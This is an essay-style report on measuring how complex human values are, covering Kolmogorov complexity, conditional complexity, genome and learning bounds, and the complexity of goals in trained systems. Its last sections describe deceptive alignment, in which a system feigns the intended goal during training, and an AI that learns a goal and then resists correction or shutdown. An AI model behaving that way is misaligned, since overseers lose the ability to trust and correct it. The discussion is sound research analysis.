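# Which formal complexity measure fits the difficulty of specifying human values

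## The claim that human values are hard to specify

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want from them. One of the field's oldest claims, the complexity of value, is that no short, directly stated goal given to a powerful AI would lead to outcomes people would judge good. Its proponents usually express this through Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from computer science defined as the length of the shortest program that prints an object. Mathematicians and physicists have proposed other measures. Some count only an object's structure and ignore its random detail, while others count the computing time needed to produce it. The claim about values could be true under one measure and false under another.

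### The thesis

Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives the fullest statement of the claim. It is a page in an online encyclopedia of alignment research written mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Yudkowsky considers an AI that its programmers must finish before they switch it on, and that can receive no further advice or other data about humans once it is running. He argues that such an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right thing.

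The claim that human values are hard to specify goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which is that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if a good goal took hardly more code than a bad one, in which case the builders could just type in the good one.

The usual evidence that human values are hard to specify is the philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. It includes life and consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, fairness, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, it is among the most comprehensive such lists anyone has suggested, though it leaves out the value that some people find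 in wilderness or in animal species.

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the items on Frankena's list reduce to one another only for an agent with little power. Even if people want freedom only because it makes them happy, the two goals lead to similar actions only when the agent is weak. A weak happiness maximizer might give people a bit more freedom, but a strong one would find something more efficient, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would drop out. He concludes that the list is "not encodable in one page of Python code". The list itself fits easily on a page, at about 600 characters, because it relies on readers already knowing what the words mean. Definitions of all the words, exact enough to tell friendship from a convincing imitation of it, would not fit.

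The older wiki entry *Complexity of value*, from LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, gives an evolutionary reason to expect many separate values. Natural selection turned each pressure on our ancestors into a psychological drive, and the drives kept operating independently of the pressures that produced them. Nothing in that process would make them reduce to a single thing. However, according to the entry, only some of these values may matter morally, and those might form a manageable set.

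Yudkowsky also contrasts values with factual reasoning, which may have a simple core of preferring simpler hypotheses and shifting belief toward the ones that fit the evidence. Selection favored people who could find fruit trees, avoid poisonous snakes and notice plots against them, and the resulting ability also works on planets and rockets. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on moral problems A, B and C may still go wrong on D, because D depends on something that the others didn't involve. This is an argument from analogy, and a convinced utilitarian would reject the premise that values have no simple core. In LessWrong's *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property*, Yudkowsky suspects that people resist this premise because the brain computes how good something is and delivers the result as a single quantity, which makes goodness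 itself seem simple.

### Three propositions behind it

Yudkowsky derives the thesis on Arbital from orthogonality and three further propositions. The first, intrinsic complexity, is that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He illustrates it with someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, where each answer contains something that nobody could have worked out from the earlier ones. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After successive corrections, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a human in a perfect simulation. The person objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good.

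The second proposition, incompressibility, says that no elegant principle captures all these facts and that no simple instruction happens to lead to good outcomes anyway. Past attempts at such a principle include Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to the compression of sensory information. Yudkowsky admits that he has no general proof against all such proposals and relies on a counting argument instead. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most 1,000-byte strings have no much shorter description. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. That bound is far too high, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits, which puts the true share below one in 10²³.

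The counting argument is sound, but it applies to strings drawn at random. Evolution and culture produced human values, and a process can produce something that looks irregular but has a short description, such as the digits of pi. The argument therefore gives only a starting presumption against any particular simple formula.

The third proposition, the fragility of value, is that leaving out or changing a small part of the specification loses most of the value of the result, so 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might yield none of it.

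### What "non-meta" excludes

The thesis, in its shortest form, is that there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". Yudkowsky explained on Arbital that a meta solution adds a level of indirection. For example, the AI could learn values from labeled examples and ask about unclear cases, model what its user means by a request, or follow coherent extrapolated volition, his own proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The thesis concerns only the direct approach, in which a programmer decides that the one true goal is X and writes X into the machine.

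A program that specifies human values indirectly could be short. In Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (2017), Yudkowsky reasons that all the information that specifies value must already be in human brains, since people cannot talk about something their brains do not point to. A program that turns observations of humans into a goal need not contain that information itself. For modest tasks, such as building one strawberry with molecular nanotechnology and then stopping, he saw no strong reason to think that the program must be long. But at the time he knew of no satisfactory proposal for one, even in principle. For example, if a signal from a human decides which of two goals counts, the AI gains by tampering with the signal to select the easier goal.

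Indirect methods have since become the usual way to build AI systems. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) accepts a strong form of the complexity of value. He argues that the criteria behind even a simple purchase multiply without limit and that people are unaware of most of the values they use, so nobody could write them all down. But he also holds that language models learn those values from the text people produce.

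As stated on Arbital, the thesis is true if, given viable and acceptable methods of AI development, there is no reliably knowable way to specify the AI's direct preferences with low algorithmic complexity and still achieve enough of the possible value. The words "viable and acceptable" exclude methods such as a Turing machine (a bare mathematical model of a computer) with perhaps 100 states that might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. Such a machine takes fewer than 2,000 bits to write down. Yudkowsky rules it out because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mistreat the minds it simulated. Both are good reasons, but neither concerns program length. So although its proponents state the thesis in terms of program length, it also depends on running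 time and on what people can know.

One commenter on the page doubted that the degree of complexity matters in practice. The commenter argued that people are so unsure of what they want that they should not commit irrevocably to any concrete goal, and that this would hold even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds. Yudkowsky replied that it matters where the complexity lies. If only humanity's distant future were hard to describe, an AI that carried out limited requests would avoid most of the trouble. But if it is also hard to say "paint all the cars pink" without getting galaxies full of pink cars, the trouble starts much sooner.

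### Turning values into a string

Formal measures of complexity apply to strings of zeros and ones, so values must first be encoded as such a string. A value function assigns every outcome a degree of goodness. We can encode one by listing a million possible outcomes in a fixed order and writing 1 for each acceptable outcome and 0 for each of the others. A program that prints the resulting million bits specifies the value function, at least over those outcomes.

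The list has to be the same for every value function being compared. Otherwise someone could put the acceptable outcomes first for each function, and any values would become a run of ones followed by a run of zeros. To keep the examples simple, the ones and zeros record only whether an outcome is acceptable, not how good it is.

A complete value function may not even exist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no consistent numerical scale can represent human values completely. Unlike a scale, a yes-or-no string doesn't have to rank two acceptable outcomes. But it must still classify outcomes where values conflict, and on Berlin's view some of those classifications would be arbitrary.

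The string describes the values, not the world they would produce. Wei Dai illustrates the difference in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) with an alien that has every human value plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with matter that feels only pleasure. The alien's values are at least as complex as ours, but the future it wants is simple. Dai suspects that humans may be a little like this. Most of our desires might be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, leaving only a few to shape the rest of the universe. An AI with just those few values could then achieve nearly all that we want, provided that values add rather than multiply. The thesis would then be false even though human values are complex, because a short goal would be good enough.

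### Three meanings of "human values"

The string whose length is to be measured depends a good deal on whether "human values" means the judgments people make now, what their brains encode, or what they would endorse on reflection. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the term does not pick out a single fixed target, and cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's division of the possible targets into instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves the target open, using "value" on LessWrong's page about the word as a placeholder for whatever the speaker ultimately wants from the future.

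Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discuss all three in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Present judgments are erratic. In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photos. Most of the men didn't notice the swap and went on to explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. In other studies, the smell of fresh bread affected people's moral judgments. A string that recorded all such judgments would be long partly because it would have to encode the effects of incidental factors like the smell of bread.

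Values in the brain have a different source of complexity. Muehlhauser and Helm review evidence that one valuation system runs on habit and another on goals, that both keep adjusting, and that the brain usually encodes value relative to a shifting reference point. Genes can specify only a fairly simple reward system, but this may not keep the description of values short. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that what a mind learns depends on its experience as well as its reward, and that the experience takes a great many bits to describe.

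The values people would hold after reflection could have a shorter description than their present values. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that they "might be simpler and easier to specify", since a person who could choose their own preferences might drop the craving for ice cream. But people would probably protect some of their desires. Someone who loves variety, or their children, has a reason to distrust any process of reflection that would remove that love. Nobody knows how much simpler reflection would make people's values, so evidence that present judgments are complex does not establish how long a description of reflective values would be.

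### Five test cases

Since nobody can write out the string for actual human values, five invented value functions stand in for it.

The simple rule, the diamond rule, comes from Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a thought experiment about an AI that wants as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. In this report's version, an outcome is acceptable if it contains more than a set amount of diamond. A short program can check this, given a description of the atoms. The thought experiment shows that a goal with a short definition can still be hard to install in an AI, because the programmers have to connect "carbon atom" to whatever model of the world the AI develops.

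In the random table, the million outcomes fall into 8,000 kinds, and a coin flip decides whether each kind is acceptable. Knowing whether one kind is acceptable therefore doesn't help predict whether another is. The table takes 8,000 bits, or 1,000 bytes, the same size as the definition in Yudkowsky's fragility example.

The rulebook also takes 8,000 bits, but its rules are about features that outcomes share, such as whether anyone suffers or is deceived. It might contain 200 rules of 40 bits each. The rules are arbitrary, in that none follows from the others or from a deeper principle. Each rule is enough to judge many kinds of outcome, so the rulebook can cover far more kinds than the table can.

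The keyed cipher gets its verdicts from a pseudorandom function. This is a short, publicly known procedure that mixes an input with a secret key and returns bits that nobody without the key can feasibly tell from coin flips. The input is the outcome's number in the list, and the key is 128 bits long. The value function is therefore a short program plus 128 bits, although its million verdicts look random.

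The replayed history turns Yudkowsky's awkward case into a value function. A very short program, which nobody could ever run, simulates evolution repeatedly until a species like ours appears, then prints that species' verdicts. Its output is the string for human values, however intricate that may be.

### Four questions for any measure

A measure that fits the claim about human values should give sensible answers to four questions.

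1. Does it count arbitrary detail that matters? Every entry in the random table decides whether some kind of outcome is acceptable, and the lack of a reason behind the entry does not make it safe to leave out.

2. Does it ignore detail that does not matter? If the smell of bread changes a verdict, most people would want an AI to disregard the change, and a measure that charges for it overstates the difficulty.

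3. Does it reflect what is already known? Defining friendship from nothing might take an enormous program. A system that has read a library of novels may need only a pointer to the right concept.

4. Does it track the work of finding the specification? The key to the cipher is 128 bits long, shorter than this sentence, but someone who had to guess it would face more than 10³⁸ possibilities.

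## Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of human values

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. If all million outcomes in the list were acceptable, the string of verdicts would be a million ones, and one line of code could print it. Printing the results of a million coin flips would almost certainly take a program that contains all the results. K(x) is never much larger than the length of x, because a program can always include the whole string.

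A program that computes a value function can read the shared list of outcomes without the list counting toward the program's length. Only the rule for evaluating outcomes from their descriptions counts.

The definition leaves open which programming language to use. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who developed the idea in the 1960s, each published a version of the invariance theorem, which limits how much the language matters. Take two languages, Python and Lisp. Someone can write an interpreter in Python that runs any Lisp program. Suppose the interpreter is c bits long. Put it in front of the shortest Lisp program for x, and the result is a Python program that prints x. The shortest Python program can be no longer than that, so

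K(x) in Python ≤ K(x) in Lisp + c

A Python interpreter written in Lisp gives a bound in the other direction, so the two measures differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

### Why nobody can compute it

We can't compute K(x) by running every program, shortest first, until one prints x, because some programs run forever and no general method can tell which ones.

No other method can compute K for every string either. Suppose a million-bit program could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with K above two million. This second program needs only the million bits plus a short loop, so it is far shorter than two million bits. Yet it prints a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out longer programs for computing K, because we can raise the threshold,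 and a higher threshold takes only a few more digits to write.

Upper bounds on K are easy to find, since any compressed file gives one once we add the length of the program that unpacks it. Lower bounds are much harder, because Chaitin showed that every sound system of axioms has a limit L above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. A short program that specifies human values would therefore prove that they are simple, but the system could not prove that their complexity exceeds L bits. The argument for complexity above L has to rely on probability and on the failure of past attempts to find a short program.

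### A language with a word for "good"

Suppose we add one instruction to Python, GOOD, which prints the million human verdicts. In the new language, human values have a complexity of a few bits. The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter for the new language, written in ordinary Python, would have to contain the whole specification of human values to carry out GOOD. The constant c is then about as large as the complexity of the values, so we can no longer learn anything useful about them from the theorem.

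*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) mentions this dependence on the language as a major criticism of K. Theorists can often ignore it because they study ever longer strings, for which a fixed constant matters less and less. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor that favors short programs makes a number of mistakes bounded by the complexity of the sequence, so a poor choice of language adds only a limited number of mistakes. The same paper found no such guarantee for AIXI, a theoretical agent that also chooses actions, and showed that a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences for it. Human values are a single string of fixed length, so the constant doesn't shrink relative to them.

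If we required a natural language, one with no special instructions, we would still have to decide which languages are natural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this choice one of the outstanding problems of the field. It shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding programs, and suggests that people may find it easier to agree on a natural encoding. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to remove the choice. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate, so he let computers emulate one another at random and looked for a stable share of the time spent on each. No such distribution exists, and Müller gives reasons to think that every other attempt must fail too. Requiring a short interpreter would exclude the language with GOOD in it, but we would first have to choose a language to write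 the interpreter in.

In practice, people who say that values are complex have in mind an ordinary programming language with no vocabulary for human concerns, as Yudkowsky did when he discussed a page of Python. This convention is reasonable for rough claims, such as that values take megabytes rather than a page, because a basic interpreter for a plain language doesn't take megabytes. It can't support precise claims. If the interpreter between two plain languages takes 10,000 bits, the theorem allows the complexities measured in them to differ by more than the length of the entire 8,000-bit rulebook.

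### Most strings have no shorter description

Yudkowsky's counting argument for incompressibility takes only a few lines to work out exactly. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes. A description of 990 bytes or fewer has at most 7,920 bits, and the number of bit strings up to that length is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁷⁹²⁰ = 2⁷⁹²¹ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ of the 1,000-byte strings have a description at least ten bytes shorter than the string itself. Dividing by 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, the total number of such strings, gives a share below 1 in 2⁷⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²³. Arbital's much weaker figure, 1 in 1,024, is roughly the result of the same calculation for a saving of ten bits instead of ten bytes.

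This applies directly to the random table, but it applies to human values only if evolution and culture were about equally likely to produce any string.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, argue that new variation in organisms is strongly biased toward forms with simple descriptions. Mutations change the instructions for building an organism, and the organism then grows from the changed instructions. Randomly typed computer programs have a similar bias. They would output a string of a million ones far more often than any particular irregular string of the same length, because a specific program of n bits has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being typed and the program for a million ones is short. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a bias toward simple forms in biomorphs, the branching figures Richard Dawkins invented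 as a simplified model of how bodies develop. The paper gives the symmetry of many protein complexes as a possible real example, since a symmetric pattern of bonds takes less information to describe.

If this holds for brains, the odds of 1 in 2⁷⁹ don't apply to values. But the evidence comes from molecules and a computer model, and the biomorph paper says clear evidence will probably be harder to find in developing organisms. A bias toward simpler forms also might not produce anything as simple as a page of code.

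### Accidental detail in the brain

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on decision theory and AI alignment, made a different argument for complexity in an exchange with Wei Dai. He said that only a few of the values an agent could have are simple when written out. For people to have one of those few, their brains would need a clean design in which some abstract goal controlled behavior. Human brains have no such design and are full of accidental detail. Expecting all of that detail to reduce to a simple summary is, for Nesov, like expecting the air in a room to settle into a regular grid in one corner. Occam's razor favors simple explanations of facts but gives no reason to expect simple goals.

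Dai asked why all that detail should count as part of a person's values. Some people with Tourette's syndrome curse at random, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others, but few people would call these facts about brains part of what a person wants. Dai doubted that he would keep even boredom, because he saw no clear reason to turn that emotion into a preference about the future. To infer complicated values from a complicated brain, Nesov would also need to argue that much of the detail survives reflection, even in people who suspect their values are simple and are inclined to discard the rest.

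Dai also thought that people's failure to find an adequate simple goal was only weak evidence that none exists, because an enormous number of goals are short enough to write by hand. There are 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible texts on a page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each, and people have examined almost none of them.

Nesov replied that he was arguing about what to assume before seeing any specific evidence. Something in the brain determines what people want, and he saw no reason to favor the possibility that it is simple. He added that even if values are simple, people who don't know the simple answer can only pass their complicated uncertainty on to an AI. Dai thought that whether the right answer is simple still mattered for planning, because someone might find a simple answer within a few decades and write it directly into a machine.

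Another participant pointed out that even utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, isn't short once someone tries to program it. They have to decide what counts as a pleasure, whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether to maximize the total or the average, and how to compare infinite worlds. Dai accepted that this was a problem for anyone who wanted to code values by hand. But he said the problem makes all values complex, so it gives no reason to think human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximizer.

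Nesov makes a strong case that the values encoded in a brain have high K. The case is weaker for reflective values, but it still has some force because the reflecting happens in the same brain. Another participant in the exchange noted that a person who begins by guarding against simplification could end up with very different values from someone who begins by welcoming it. If so, the complexity of reflective values may vary from person to person, and a single figure for "human values" would hide that variation.

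### An upper bound from the genome

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user can specify. A man uses it to get his mother out of a burning building, and specifies the outcome by her distance from the building's center. The device blows up the building, which throws her body a long way. Ruling out every such result one by one would require a table of his verdicts on every possible course of events. His brain doesn't contain that table, but he can infer that the explosion is bad because he wants his mother to live. All his judgments therefore have a finite description much shorter than the table, but Yudkowsky writes that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small". In a 2024 note, he stressed that his point was about the complexity of what an AI has to want, and that he had never meant that a superintelligence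 would fail to understand or predict human values.

The genome gives a rough idea of how large the finite number could be. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky traces people's many separate drives to DNA, which built brains that found things such as fatty food, sex and strong alliances rewarding because they had tended to lead to descendants. If all these drives come from DNA, their description needn't be longer than the DNA.

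*The complete sequence of a human genome* gives a length of 3,054,815,472 base pairs for one copy of each chromosome except Y. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes two bits to encode, so the total is about 6.1 billion bits, or 764 megabytes.

Much of this DNA probably does nothing that matters here. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports an estimate that natural selection has preserved at least 332 million bases across the mammals, or 83 megabytes. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a limit of 25 megabytes in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He reasoned that mammals undergo about one bit of selection per generation and that copying errors affect about one base in 100 million, so selection could maintain only about 100 million meaningful bases. But his own simulation failed to reproduce the result, and he advised readers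 not to cite the calculation. *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins) calculates more formally how much information selection can put into a genome, using simple models of sexual and asexual reproduction.

If the genome is a program, the machine that runs it is a fertilized egg in a womb. To print a newborn's drives, a program on an ordinary computer would need the genome, the starting state of the egg, and a simulation of the relevant chemistry. This is the problem of the language constant again, and nobody knows how many bits the simulation would take.

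Even with that allowance, the bound only limits how complex innate drives can be, and doesn't show that they are complex. If Yudkowsky's thousand desires were literally a thousand, and each took 1,000 bits to define, they would fill 125 kilobytes, which is a tiny fraction of the genome but far more than a page. A page of 3,000 characters would also fit within the bound, so we can't use the size of the genome to determine whether he or someone who thinks values are simple is right.

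### What upbringing and culture add

People also acquire values after birth, and the genome can't contain what they learn. Yudkowsky accepted this when discussing his 25-megabyte limit, saying that a brain's algorithmic complexity starts to increase once its neurons are exposed to the environment.

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections individually. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and that naming the target of each connection takes about 37 bits. A full wiring diagram would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. Zador concludes that in large brains the genome supplies rules for wiring and leaves the individual connections to development and learning. A single rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors", can wire a grid of any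 size. But *Lost in translation* concludes from a similar comparison that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. If values depend on the part that varies, their description has to include individual experience, or at least its effects.

Most of those 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits probably have nothing to do with values, and estimates of what people learn are far smaller. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an adult has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about English, nearly all of it the meanings of words. They allow 300 bits for each meaning. At that rate, the roughly 40 terms on Frankena's list would take 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. However, those 300 bits only locate a word within a range of meanings that the learner can already represent, so they aren't enough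 to define a term like friendship from scratch.

Mollica and Piantadosi cite an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that a person remembers around a billion bits in total. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the information throughput of human behavior is about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather about a billion bits per second. This gives a more generous limit. At 10 bits per second, day and night, a person would take in 5.7 billion bits by age 18, nearly as much as the genome holds, and about 25 billion by age 80. Scientific American reports Zheng and Meister's conclusion that a lifetime's learning would fit on a small thumb drive.

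Together, the genome and 80 years of experience come to about 31 billion bits, or just under four gigabytes. This is not a strict limit, because it leaves out the simulation of the egg, and the senses may shape the brain in ways that the figure of 10 bits per second doesn't capture. It also covers only one person. But it suggests that upbringing and culture might multiply the genome bound by only about five.

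### How the five value functions score

K gives the five invented value functions the following scores. A "short program" here means very roughly 2,000 bits or less, and the list of outcomes is assumed to record features such as suffering and deception.

| Value function | Approximate K | What takes up the length |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond rule | A short program | A test for carbon atoms bonded to four others |
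| Random table | 8,000 bits plus a short program | The coin flips |
| Rulebook | 8,000 bits plus a short program | 200 rules of 40 bits each |
| Keyed cipher | 128 bits plus a short program | The key and the mixing procedure |
| Replayed history | A short program | The simulation of evolution |

K gives the random table and the rulebook the same score, as it should if it is meant to count arbitrary detail that matters. A program can't work out the entries of either one from a deeper principle, so it has to contain them all. In this respect, K captures what Yudkowsky meant by many independent facts.

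Kolmogorov complexity does much worse with detail that doesn't matter. Suppose someone judges by the rulebook, but the smell of bread and similar distractions flip a random 1% of the million verdicts. A program that prints the resulting string has to record which 10,000 verdicts changed, which takes about 81,000 bits. The complexity rises from about 8,000 bits to 89,000, although the person's principles are the same. K alone can't show whether a description is long because of moral distinctions or because of mistakes. Measures that separate structure from noise are designed to avoid this problem.

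K also doesn't account for what is already known, except through the choice of description language. Conditioning K on data about humans accounts for that knowledge more explicitly.

The replayed history shows that K has little to do with the work of finding or using a specification. Human values have a lower K than the rulebook in that example because K doesn't count the running time that makes the replay infeasible. The keyed cipher raises a similar problem, since K counts the length of the key but not the work of guessing it. Real human values might not have a program as short as the replay. If accidents of history shaped them, the program would have to specify which of all the possible histories is ours. Picking one species out of a hundred billion takes only 37 bits, but each additional independent coin flip that affected our values would add a bit.

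Finally, K allows no errors. A program that gets 999,999 verdicts right and one wrong prints a different string, so it doesn't count. In the bread example, an 8,000-bit program would get 99% of the verdicts right, and most people would prefer it to the exact one. Leaving one rule out of the rulebook also saves about 40 bits, whether that rule concerns the color of park benches or requires that someone be conscious to enjoy the future.

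## Complexity given information about humans

If an AI can study people after its builders finish it, its code doesn't have to contain all the information about human values. The conditional complexity K(V|D) measures how much the code still has to contain. It is the length of the shortest program that prints V, the string of verdicts that represents a value function, when given D, some body of data about humans, as input. D could be a record of what people have said and done, a brain scan, or a world model, the part of a trained AI system that represents how the world works.

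Because a program can ignore D, K(V|D) can't be much larger than K(V), but it can be far smaller. Suppose D is a scan of all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in Zador's estimate of the brain's wiring, and the 8,000-bit rulebook appears in one stretch of it. A program then needs only the positions where the rulebook starts and ends. Each position takes 52 bits, so 104 bits and a short copying routine replace the 8,000. Real brains don't store values in one readable stretch, so a real program would also need instructions for extracting them, and K(V|D) includes the length of those instructions.

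### The chain rule

One way to print both V and D is to print D first and then use it to help print V. According to the chain rule, no other way is much shorter:

K(V, D) ≈ K(D) + K(V|D)

Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved that the two sides differ by at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of K(V, D). That logarithm is only about 30 when the strings are billions of bits long.

Half of the proof is easy, because a program for D followed by a program for V given D prints both strings. For the other half, let n = K(V, D), and list every pair of strings that some program of n bits or fewer can print. The list has fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ pairs. Suppose D appears in about 2ᵐ of them. Given D, we can identify V by its place among those pairs, which takes about m bits. At most about 2ⁿ⁺¹⁻ᵐ strings can appear in about 2ᵐ or more pairs, so identifying D by its place among those strings takes about n − m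 bits. Together the two descriptions take about n bits, and the logarithmic term covers the bits needed to write down n and m.

We could also print V first and then D, which gives K(V) + K(D|V). Setting the two sums equal and rearranging gives

K(V) − K(V|D) ≈ K(D) − K(D|V)

The left side is the number of bits that D saves in describing V, and the right side is the number that V saves in describing D. Data about people can therefore shorten the description of their values only as far as their values help explain the data. A star catalog would save nothing because human values don't help explain it. Arbital describes a related concern about labeled examples, which may not include any case that depends on a particular 50 of the 1,000 bytes in a definition. Unless something else in the data reveals those 50 bytes, they remain part of K(V|D).

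For the five invented value functions, let D be a record of the correct verdicts on a random half of the million outcomes. The program has to supply the verdicts on the other half.

| Value function | K without the record | K with the record | How the program uses the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond rule | A short program | A short program | It doesn't need to |
| Random table | 8,000 bits plus a short program | A short program | It finds a recorded outcome of the same kind and copies the verdict |
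| Rulebook | 8,000 bits plus a short program | A short program, plus up to 40 bits for each rule that never came up | It tries every rulebook until one fits |
| Keyed cipher | 128 bits plus a short program | A short program | It tries every key until one fits |
| Replayed history | A short program | A short program | It doesn't need to |

All five now have short descriptions, because the record contains nearly all the missing information. But nobody could run the program that tries 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ rulebooks, or even the one that tries 2¹²⁸ keys. K(V|D) depends on whether the information is in the data, not on how much work extracting it takes.

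### A short rule for finding values

According to the same encyclopedia's page on *updated deference*, the shortest rule that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns V is plausibly much shorter than the shortest direct statement of V. In the terms used here, K(V|D) is plausibly much smaller than K(V). But as of 2017, no formal proposal for such a rule had survived criticism. Coherent extrapolated volition was only an informal suggestion, and it didn't seem possible to write it as a simple function of an AI's sense data. People disagree about how much language models have changed this since then.

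The page is mainly about whether an AI that is unsure of its own goal would let people switch it off. Suppose the AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which. If they reach for the off switch, it should conclude that it has been pursuing the wrong goal, and cooperate. However, it might expect to do better by watching people until it knows which goal is right and then pursuing that goal itself. After that, it would have no reason to defer to anyone.

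This would be fine if the rule for learning from people were correct. If the rule were wrong, the AI would study all the evidence, settle on a wrong goal, and resist correction just as if its builders had written that goal in directly. A low K(V|D) means the builders have less to write, but mistakes in what they write are just as dangerous.

### Goals inside a trained system

Training adjusts a modern AI system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until the system performs well. Nobody writes V into the system. Many different goals could lead to the same good performance, so we also need to know which of them training is likely to produce.

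*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and others, compares possible goals by their "description complexity given a good world model". Any system that performs well needs a good world model, whatever its goal, so the length of the world model is about the same in every case and can be left out of the comparison. If V is the intended goal and W is the world model, the complexity of the goal is K(V|W).

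That number matters only in comparison with the complexity of rival goals. The paper considers three kinds of system that would do well in training. The first has the intended goal built in. The second has a pointer to the part of its world model that represents that goal. The third has an unrelated long-term goal, but behaves as its trainers want because it has worked out that this will help it achieve its own goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. A deceptive system doesn't need human preferences in its goal, because it can work out from its world model what its trainers want to see. If training favors simplicity, the relevant comparison is therefore between K(V|W) and K(G|W), where G is the simplest long-term goal that would lead a system to behave this way.

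According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, predicting the next word is a simple enough goal to compete with any other, but satisfying human preferences is not. Even a system with a perfect world model would still need to know how to compute those preferences from facts about the world. A pointer to the preferences would be shorter than a full definition but might still take many bits.

Hubinger explains why in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A duckling can find its mother with the simple pointer "the first thing I see", but this fails if a human hatched the egg. Similarly, a system meant to do what people want might instead point to whatever a certain computer contains, or to whatever the head of the company says. These pointers usually agree with what people want, and training has to correct them in each kind of case where they don't.

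In his report on scheming AIs, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the intended goal probably requires very little extra complexity. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters has learned 10,000 or more concepts about as complicated as honesty, and that together they take up no more than 1% of its parameters. Each concept then takes up about a million parameters at most, a millionth of the whole. Even a deceptive system needs these concepts to understand its trainers, so the only extra complexity comes from pointing to one of them as a goal. Pointing to one entry in a list of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of the model.

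Whether 50 bits is a small number depends on why training favors simplicity. If simple goals do better because they leave more parameters free for other uses, 50 parameters hardly matter. But if the chance of finding a goal halves with each additional bit, a difference of 50 bits makes the intended goal 10¹⁵ times less likely. Carlsmith doubts that training works so mechanically. If it did, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because hydrogen was easier to specify.

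His estimate also assumes that the right V is already among the model's concepts. A model might have one concept for what people say they want and another for what they buy, but none for what they would want after reflection. Specifying what they would want after reflection would then take a longer program.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Data about human behavior includes people's mistakes. Random mistakes are fairly harmless. If distractions flip a random 1% of the recorded verdicts, a program can look for the rulebook that fits best and ignore the exceptions. But suppose the smell of bread always makes someone more lenient. A rulebook with an extra rule about bread then fits the record better than the one the person believes in, and nothing in the record shows that the extra rule is a mistake.

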